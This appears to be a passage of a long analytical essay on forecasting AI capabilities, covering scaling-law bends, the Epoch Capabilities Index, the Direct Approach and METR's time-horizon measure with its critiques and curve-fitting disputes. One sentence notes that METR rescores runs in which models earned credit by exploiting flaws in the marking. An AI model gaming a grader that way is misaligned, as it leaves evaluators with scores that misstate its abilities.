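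Ethan Caballero and colleagues tried a more flexible family in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), which joins several power laws with smooth bends. Their formula also shows why a bend is so hard to foresee. A single bend at scale d multiplies the ordinary power law by

(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−gf)

where x is the scale of the model, g is the change in slope and f is larger for gentler bends. When x is far below d, this factor is practically 1 whatever the value of g. With g at 0.3 and f at 0.5, for instance, it lowers the curve by 0.15 per cent at a tenth of d, which ordinary noise would hide, and by half at ten times d. The data from before a sharp bend cannot reveal where it will come or which way the curve will turn. A gentle bend may leave earlier traces, if the measurements are precise enough.

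### Testing predictions of scores

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting scores on 66 tasks. Their own method is a small neural network trained on open training runs to learn how accuracy tends to develop. It takes a model's scores from the first 20 per cent of training, along with the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws.

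The researchers gave the logistic laws the true future loss, which no real forecaster would have, so all of the laws' error came from predicting scores from loss. Their error was about four times as large on models from unfamiliar families, including one with a different architecture, as on new runs of familiar models. The broken power laws also received the true loss, but they beat the logistic laws on only four of ten results reported separately.

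An error of 3.56 points should be judged against how little these scores varied. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic law and 2.0 for the neural network. About 90 per cent of the network's improvement came from learning flexibly from past scores, and only 10 per cent from the token probabilities. Adding average loss to past scores did not improve the forecasts, which counts against the assumption that loss is the natural basis for forecasting scores.

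The test falls far short of forecasting the abilities of leading models years ahead. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, all the tasks were classification tasks, and the network was given the beginning of each run it predicted. Other methods, such as observational scaling laws and the method behind OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-4, use earlier models to forecast a later one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

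Errors on single tasks partly cancel when a forecaster averages over many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this in a way that also copes with saturation, by joining old and new benchmarks through the models that took both. It uses another logistic formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

Each model has one capability value, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The fitting program estimates all these values together from the table of scores, without using dates or compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index uses a different scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

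Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs to gain about 35 capability points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year, so at that rate the rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Someone who looked only at the ARC-AGI scores might well describe the rise as emergence.

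The naive forecast was a gain of 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is equal to the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 every year, or about 13 points on the published scale. The best model scored 150.3 in October 2025, when the forecast began, and by 1 September 2026 the best score was 162.5. The gain so far, 12 points in eleven months, is almost exactly the naive rate, but the comparison is rough because Epoch AI has recalculated the index since the forecast.

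A forecast made a year earlier would have done worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Extending the slower trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. This was a bend of the kind Caballero and colleagues describe, and it does not appear in the earlier scores.

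A single capability score may be enough for some uses, but it omits differences between tasks. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability would suggest and worse on one that involves images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* interprets the forecast for October 2028 by converting it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion assumes that a relationship found among existing models will hold for much more capable ones.

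In August 2026, *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested the single-number assumption on economic benchmarks, which are meant to resemble paid work. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and used scores from the company Artificial Analysis rather than the ECI. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation. A model with three underlying abilities explained 81 per cent, but this small gain reversed under tree-based prediction methods.

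This is good evidence that one index ranks models sensibly across quite different tests, but weaker evidence about jobs. Zhu's predictors for one economic benchmark included the other three, and the analysis had no measure of actual work. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, and release date and scale alone explained 46 per cent of the variation.

### Forecasting from loss alone

Epoch AI's Direct Approach does not use benchmarks. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's output from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. They then ask how much text a judge would need to tell the two apart.

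If the scaling law's h is the true unpredictability of human text, then the excess loss, L − h, is the average evidence per token that a machine wrote the text. A perfect judge who starts with even odds and wants 90 per cent confidence needs about 1.76/(L − h) tokens. Human judges need more, so the method multiplies this number by a slowdown factor, whose median guess is 53.

The original fit gives Chinchilla an excess loss of 0.227. A perfect judge would need about 8 tokens to tell the model's text from human writing, and a human judge would need about 410. Epoch AI's default threshold for AI that could transform the economy is based on the length of a scientific paper and ranges from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. For a human judge to need that many, the excess loss would have to fall to 0.0044, about 1/51 of Chinchilla's. The original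 fit implies that this would take eleven orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used, while the 2024 refit implies fewer than nine. The experiments behind both fits covered a compute range of about four orders of magnitude.

The resulting forecast "from loss" also depends heavily on opinion. Epoch AI polled its own staff to set the slowdown factor and the threshold. The method gives only an upper bound on the compute needed, since a program can be very good at Go without playing like a person. Epoch AI therefore lowered the estimate by a fraction it chose to get a central value. A deeper problem is that h is a fitted floor, which describes what one kind of model can reach on one collection of text. If another kind could go lower, L − h would not measure the distance from human writing.

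Combined with trends in algorithms, hardware and spending, the default version gives a median date of 2029, with a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 90 per cent chance by 2084. Epoch AI says these figures illustrate what extrapolation implies and are not its overall view. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* examined an earlier version, whose median was 2033. Raising the threshold tenfold, as if a model had to pass for human over ten papers instead of one, moved the median to 2057. In a related version of the code, replacing the original Chinchilla constants with the corrected ones moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

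## What a task time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is well known in large part because it measures a model's ability in hours of human work. The 17-week horizon forecast for October 2028 is easier to picture than a capability score of 4.4. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

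The hours in a time horizon describe how long a task takes a person, though people often read them as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

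### From tasks to a single number

METR starts with tasks that a person or a model can do from written instructions and that a program can score. The original suite had 170 tasks: 66 single-step tasks from SWAA that take people a few seconds, 97 software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours or more.

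METR then times paid professionals, called baseliners, as they do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an estimate, usually from an expert.

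Next come the models. METR's staff give each model a scaffold, adjust it on a small separate set of tasks, and launch six runs on every task in the main suite. Reviewers look for runs in which the model earned credit by exploiting a flaw in the marking, and rescore them. Each run ends as a pass or a fail, and a program fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

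Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. With β at 1, the formula makes the odds of success equal to h/t. An h of 60 minutes fits both results exactly, since 60/15 gives odds of 4 to 1 and 60/240 gives odds of 1 to 4, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour. The same curve predicts success on 67 per cent of half-hour tasks and 33 per cent of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so the program finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

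The example also shows how much a few tasks can change the horizon. Suppose the suite has 15 four-hour tasks and the model solved three of them. If it had solved five, its success rate on those tasks would be 33 per cent, and the horizon would be 95 minutes instead of 60.

A 50 per cent success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the model always passes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same task again therefore adds little information, and the precision of the horizon estimate depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

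### How precise the horizons are

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It computes the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs from the existing data, fitting the curve to each sample, and measuring how much the horizon varies. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main designers, wrote in a January 2026 post for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

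The intervals are wide because the suite has few tasks about as long as the best models' horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post of December 2025, notes that the best models of that year had horizons of between one and four hours, but only 14 tasks in the original suite were that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 per cent of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four hours, which are mostly cybersecurity contests. The fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. The post adds that the subjects of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar material.

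In January 2026, METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that includes 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and its uncertainty interval narrowed, though it still ran from under three hours to over twelve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a much wider interval, from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

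When a model fails so few tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate drops below half, so the program has to extend the curve past the longest tasks. Improving on short tasks can then lower a model's horizon. For example, suppose a model solves 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 60 per cent of four-hour tasks, the longest in its suite. The curve through those two points reaches 50 per cent at 12.6 hours. If the model improves to 90 per cent on the 15-minute tasks and stays at 60 per cent on the four-hour tasks, the curve gets steeper and the horizon falls to 7.5 hours.

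Alexander Barry saw the same thing in real data in a March 2026 analysis for METR. When he counted every Opus 4.6 run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, which is better than the model actually did, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Barry also explained that METR's fitting program had mistakenly penalized steep curves. METR had just removed the penalty, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35 per cent, which is still inside the published intervals.

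In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with suite 1.1.

### The longer suite of November 2026

METR responded to this ceiling with a longer suite, TH2, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, some of which requires judgement. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on the new suite that take a person about a working week.

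Adding harder tasks addresses the main defect of suite 1.1 at the top end, which was that models failed too few tasks. But harder tasks alone don't provide more measured human times, which were already scarce. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in suite 1.1 and used estimates for the other 26. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled labour. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid HCAST baseliners, that would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and all four attempts might fail.

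Longer tasks also make the unit harder to interpret. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and a manager, but METR's original tasks involved neither. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who gets none. He concludes that there is no right answer based on the existing tasks. The forecast of 17 weeks for 2028 has the same ambiguity.

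### The objection to the vertical axis

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2025) praised the care METR took in building its tasks, singling out an exercise in matching payments across currencies and time zones that took human experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. But they objected to turning such times into a scale. The time people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time they take to answer a question depends on the subject, the wording, their experience and the tools they have. METR had given GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes. Marcus and Davis estimated that one reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks would have put it at 30 seconds and another at 20 minutes. They argued that nobody can use the graph for prediction without a meaningful axis.

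METR accepts much of this. Its staff describe a horizon as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks, and expect it to vary by orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Kwa mentions a result that is a problem for the method even within software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should roughly follow the hours a job needs, and Kwa does not know why the correlation is missing.

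Still, the axis is not arbitrary on METR's own tasks, because models fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, a reader removed the very short SWAA tasks and fitted the relationship again. Human time then explained about half of the variation in average success, down from 83 per cent, but the slope hardly changed. Human time is therefore a useful but loose predictor. Marcus and Davis are right that you can't tell from a task's length alone whether a given model will complete it. Their stronger claim, that the graph is useless for prediction, would be true only if the relationship were absent or changed from year to year.

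### The objection to the human times

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), criticized the measurements themselves and concluded that the graph's flaws could not be fixed. METR did not comment on the article before publication, but its staff have addressed most of the same points elsewhere.

The original HCAST times rest on 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three a task. METR's employees found the engineers who attempted them mainly through their own professional networks. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from such a sample to software engineers, let alone to "humans". Barry's analysis supports the concern that the times are noisy. It finds that 80 per cent of individual times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of the estimates within a factor of four. Allowing for this noise might lower the best models' horizons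 by around 30 per cent, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent cut. Kwa replies that METR deliberately did only enough work to establish the trend, because each task and timing was so expensive.

*Little familiarity with the work.* When METR gave baseliners real issues from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the baseliners. Witkin argues that this shows the human times, and so the horizons, are inflated. METR says its times probably overestimate what an expert would need and describe someone new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. That definition is coherent, but if the ratio from METR's code held in general, a model with a 12-hour horizon would match only 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the system.

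Baseliners were paid by the hour, so they earned more the longer they took, which Witkin calls bizarre in a study of how long tasks take. Bonuses were meant to counter this, including one for the fastest person on each task, equal to the hourly rate times the average duration. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, taking an extra hour would earn $80 but put a $320 bonus at risk. If three baseliners were equally fast, each would have a one-in-three chance of the bonus, for an expected value of about $107, more than the $80 from delaying. So the pay rewarded delay mainly for people who doubted they would win.

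Other features of the design pushed the times down. Baseliners could abandon a task, METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, and only successful attempts counted. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that this makes the times for hard tasks too low. The contributor trusts METR's estimates even less than its timings. Nobody completed the contributor's own task while being timed, so its length came mainly from the hours a playtester reported. METR paid both the contributor and the playtester more when the reported hours were higher.

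Models may have memorised solutions to some of the tasks in training. Witkin estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite had public solutions, and that nearly two thirds carried some risk of contamination. METR's own count for suite 1.1 is lower, at 28 of 157 HCAST tasks and all five from RE-Bench. Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most moved by 5 to 10 per cent, some up and some down, which is evidence against widespread memorisation. But the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were removed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry suspects that the model is just good at optimisation problems, which are what RE-Bench contains.

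*Unrealistic tasks.* METR's tasks seldom punish a single mistake and rarely involve scarce resources, and their environments don't change while the model works. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences from real work and scored each longer task on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model at the time passed more than 30 per cent of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence from one developer, estimating that agents succeeded on 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks that October.

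Together, these objections make it unsafe to treat a time horizon as the length of job one can give a model. Most of them do not settle whether the trend is wrong, and Witkin anticipated that defenders would say so.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026), reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve implicitly assumes that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and inferred each task's difficulty from which models solved it. They then estimated from the data how difficulty changes with human time, requiring only that it never falls as human time increases.

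Difficulty for models rose steadily with task length over most of the range but stayed almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's graph.

For example, suppose a two-minute task has a difficulty of 2.0, a 30-minute task 2.2, and a 7.5-hour task 3.4. If a model's ability rises from 2.0 to 2.2, its horizon grows fifteenfold. For the horizon to grow fifteenfold again, the model needs an improvement six times as large. METR's scale thus illustrates the complaint in the forum post that capability has no good y-axis.

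To test their curve on data it had not been fitted to, they split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their two statistical models beat the best version of METR's method on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

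Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat stretch. One possible cause is that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, according to METR notes quoted by Witkin. That would increase the time a person takes without making the task harder for a model.

In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and then rescaled the result to fit METR's scale. It matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, so METR's graph may show ability accurately on a slightly mislabeled axis. They do not dispute the exponential rise, which is a pattern in the results rather than an assumption of the method, because the fitting does not use release dates. But they assumed that METR's human times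 are sound and its tasks representative, so their work does not answer Witkin.

The warning about longer suites matters for forecasts because nobody knows how difficulty rises with human time beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were flat again between one week and ten, a small improvement in a model could raise its horizon from one week to ten. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, years of progress might hardly raise the horizon.

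The 80% horizon is also disputed. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR overstates it by about a factor of ten, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Barry thinks the published 80% figures are, if anything, too low. Moss agrees that his correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, since it lowers the whole trend line evenly.

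### Errors that move points and errors that tilt the line

The difference can be put in a formula. Suppose METR assigns a task a length of m and its true length is

t = k × m^a

If a is 1, every length is wrong by the same factor, k, so the points on the graph move up or down together and the doubling time stays the same. If all the lengths were ten times too long, a forecast date would move 3.3 doublings later, which is a little over a year if each doubling takes four months. If a is not 1, the error grows with task length, and a doubling time of D becomes D/a.

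Witkin expects the exponent a to be below 1, because specialists might shorten a long task a great deal and a one-minute task hardly at all. Suppose the one-minute times are right, but a specialist would need only 100 minutes for tasks listed at 1,000. Then a is two thirds, and a doubling time of four months becomes six, though growth is still exponential. Kwa uses the same arithmetic to argue that such errors cannot affect the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

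The defence is weaker for recent progress, which covers a much shorter part of the range. A threefold error that built up entirely between one-hour and 16-hour tasks would reduce four doublings to 2.4. Kwa reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no human timings.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the long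 tasks are longer than their recorded times and true progress is faster than the graph shows, the opposite of what Witkin suspects. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Changing the tasks has already changed the slope of the trend by more than that. These are METR's 50% time horizons, in minutes, for six models on both task suites.

| Model | Original suite | Suite 1.1 | Change |
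|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are small compared with the intervals, though for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the old and new estimates each lie outside the other's interval. The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the increase from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5 grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR chose the new tasks without rigid criteria, and it attributes this change to their slightly different mix of difficulty.

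The slope could also be wrong even if every human time is correct. Developers train models heavily on problems that a program can grade, and Kwa admits that it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well models do in real work. If each generation of models gets more of this training, the overestimate grows with the release date and makes progress look faster than it is, whereas a constant overestimate would shift the line without changing its slope. Reanalysing METR's results cannot detect a growing overestimate, because they all come from tasks of this kind. Detecting it requires a comparison with ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolated horizons with records from inside OpenAI and finds that the gap is widening.

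## Fitting a curve to few points

Even if every horizon on METR's graph were exact, a forecaster would still have to choose which points to use and what curve to draw through them, and there are few points. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had horizons for 33 models on its original suite by January 2026 and counted 17 of them as state of the art. On the newer suite it had horizons for 14 models, 11 of them state of the art.

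A forecaster must choose at least five things: when the trend starts, which models belong to the frontier, what family of curve to use, what success rate to require, and how to measure the distance between the curve and the points. Three start dates, two definitions of the frontier, four curves, two success rates and two measures of error allow 96 forecasts, and a choice between two task suites doubles that to 192. That is close to the two hundred trading strategies in Saks's example of overfitting, although these forecasts overlap much more than trading strategies do. A forecaster can overfit without trying them all or intending to mislead. Someone who sees on the graph that recent progress is faster and starts the line there has used the data to choose the method.

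### What a start date is worth

The well-known doubling time of seven months comes from frontier models since 2019 on METR's original suite. METR's first report also suggested a doubling time of about four months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate used only six data points. By January 2026, with more models, the estimate since 2024 on the original suite was 109 days, or 3.6 months.

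The horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours, the most that METR considers reliable on suite 1.1, to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That would take about 24 months at a doubling time of seven months, 14 months at four, and 12 months at 3.6. The table repeats the calculation with METR's unrounded figures.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time (days) | Months from 16 to 167 hours |
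|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | Original | 196 | 21.8 |
| 2023 onward | Original | 165 | 18.4 |
| 2023 onward | 1.1 | 131 | 14.5 |
| 2024 onward | Original | 109 | 12.1 |
| 2024 onward | 1.1 | 89 | 9.8 |

Rounding the doubling time from 196 days up to seven months adds two months to the wait. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens it by nearly ten months, without changing any measurements. By comparison, each of the errors in human times that ErnestScribbler tested changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. METR's 95 per cent interval for the trend since 2019 runs from 162 to 223 days, which excludes the 109 days it found for the period since 2024. The interval covers uncertainty about the tasks and runs, but not about which start date to use.

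A short period also gives each model more influence on the fitted trend. Suppose six models, evenly spaced over two years, lie exactly on a line that doubles every four months. If METR then overestimates the last one by a factor of two, the fitted doubling time falls to 3.6 months. With fifteen models spread over six years and a true doubling time of seven months, the same error would lower the fitted doubling time only to 6.8 months. An error that large is quite possible, given how wide METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could yet tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

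People looking at the same graph have therefore used quite different rates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the doubling time within 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. The AI 2027 team used a median of 4.5 months in April 2025. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), Eli Lifland and his co-authors explain that the team had raised it to between 5.5 and 6 months by December. A few months later, their group switched to suite 1.1 and added newly tested models. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists both changes among the reasons Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

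Results from 2026 favour the faster rates. On suite 1.1, METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 320 minutes. A year of growth from there gives about 17 hours at a seven-month doubling time, 43 hours at four months and 54 hours at 3.6. By November 2026, recent models could reportedly finish week-long tasks, about 40 hours of work, on the longer suite of Kinniment and colleagues. The change of suite makes this comparison rough, but 17 hours looks much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* started from the slower trend and raised the result a little, to a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February.

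The people who started their trend line in 2024 seem to have noticed a real change of pace. But they chose that date after seeing the acceleration, so only results from later models could confirm that the choice was right.

### Which models count as the frontier

Forecasters usually keep only models that set a record, because they want to know what the best AI can do. This favours models with lucky measurements. Suppose four equally able models come out together and the typical error in a horizon is a factor of 1.5. The highest estimate will, on average, be about 1.5 times the true horizon. If developers release more models each year, each record comes from a larger group, so the overestimate grows and the trend line becomes slightly too steep. Including every model would avoid this bias but would mix in small and cheap models that were never meant to set records.

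The fitted curve can also depend on the cut-off date. In the dispute over whether progress was already levelling off, stopping data collection just before the release of an unusually strong model gave a different curve from waiting a few weeks.

### A sigmoid through fifteen models

The best-known case for a plateau is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026), by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. METR had reported that an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) fitted to its data would not start to slow until far in the future. Ge and his co-authors fitted one themselves and found that the slowdown had already begun.

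They took METR's 50% horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their curve was

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ values set the steepness and timing. A sigmoid rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point, then flattens toward the ceiling. The inflection came out at 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. These figures are in minutes squared, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

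The gap is weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it seems. Ge and his co-authors measured both errors on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves, and their sigmoid has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two. A sigmoid is nearly exponential far below its ceiling, so with a high enough ceiling it can match any exponential as closely as one likes. The best sigmoid therefore can never fit the past worse than the best exponential when both are judged by the same measure of error, even if growth is truly exponential.

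METR and Ge also used different measures of error to fit their curves. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts equally at any length. Ge and his co-authors minimised errors in minutes, then judged both curves in minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, so a curve that puts it at 10.8 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 29 to the sum of squares. For GPT-5, at 138 minutes, a miss of 20 per cent adds 762. The GPT-5 miss therefore counts 26 times as much as the GPT-4 miss when errors are measured in minutes, but only about a fourteenth as much when they are measured in logarithms.

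A sigmoid can therefore score well while fitting only the last few models. For example, suppose a sigmoid has a ceiling of 200 minutes and the paper's inflection date, and passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025. It puts GPT-4 at about six seconds, which is too low by a factor of 50, yet the squared error for GPT-4 is only 28 square minutes.

Measuring error in raw minutes gives almost no weight to the first four of the six years, so it cannot settle whether growth over the whole period was exponential. The choice is still defensible, because someone who cares about the next model has reason to give recent models more weight, and Nguyen and Fithian's work shows that equal steps in the logarithm of human time are not equal steps in difficulty either.

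Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the curves were fitted to optimise different things, and they say continued exponential growth is plausible. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

### The ceiling and what came after

The sigmoid did imply a forecast, though, because its ceiling is always twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, had one of 109 minutes. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

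Claude Opus 4.5 came out within weeks of the last model in the sample. Eleven days before the date on the paper, METR published estimates of its horizon, which were 289 minutes on the original suite and 320 on the new one. Both are well above the 200-minute ceiling, although their intervals were wide enough to include it. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5 hours. The new suite raises some recent models' horizons by up to 55 per cent, but raising the ceiling by that much brings it only to 310 minutes. By May 2026 METR was assessing models with horizons near or beyond 16 hours, nearly five times the original ceiling.

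METR's seven-month doubling trend also predicted poorly. Extended from METR's 173-minute estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it gives just under four hours for February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. This exponential trend still had the right general direction, whereas the sigmoid ruled out a result that came within three months.

Ge and his co-authors had a second and more interesting proposal, which separates a model's basic ability from what it gains by reasoning at length:

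horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own sigmoid. Since the parts multiply, a new technology can drive growth as an older one levels off, and the total can look like one long exponential. The paper proves a version of this for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. Growth is exponential before the first inflection, slows gradually as each part flattens, and stops after the last. When the model is fitted to METR's data, the base ability passes its inflection in November 2024 and reasoning passes its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards.

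The evidence for this version was also a comparison of in-sample errors. The two-part sigmoid had an error of 204, a flexible spline 512, and a two-part exponential 2,875. But the two-part exponential can reproduce METR's simple exponential, which had an error of 340, by setting the contribution of reasoning to almost nothing, so it should fit at least as well. It fit worse because Ge and his co-authors fitted the two-part curves to passes and failures on individual tasks, then scored them on minutes. The errors are therefore little evidence of which shape is right.

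Models were reported to be finishing week-long tasks in November, which counts against the July plateau. The paper allows for this by saying that growth will stop unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. That may be true, but nobody specified in advance what would qualify as a breakthrough, so continued growth can always be taken as a sign that one occurred.

### Four curves that agree about the past

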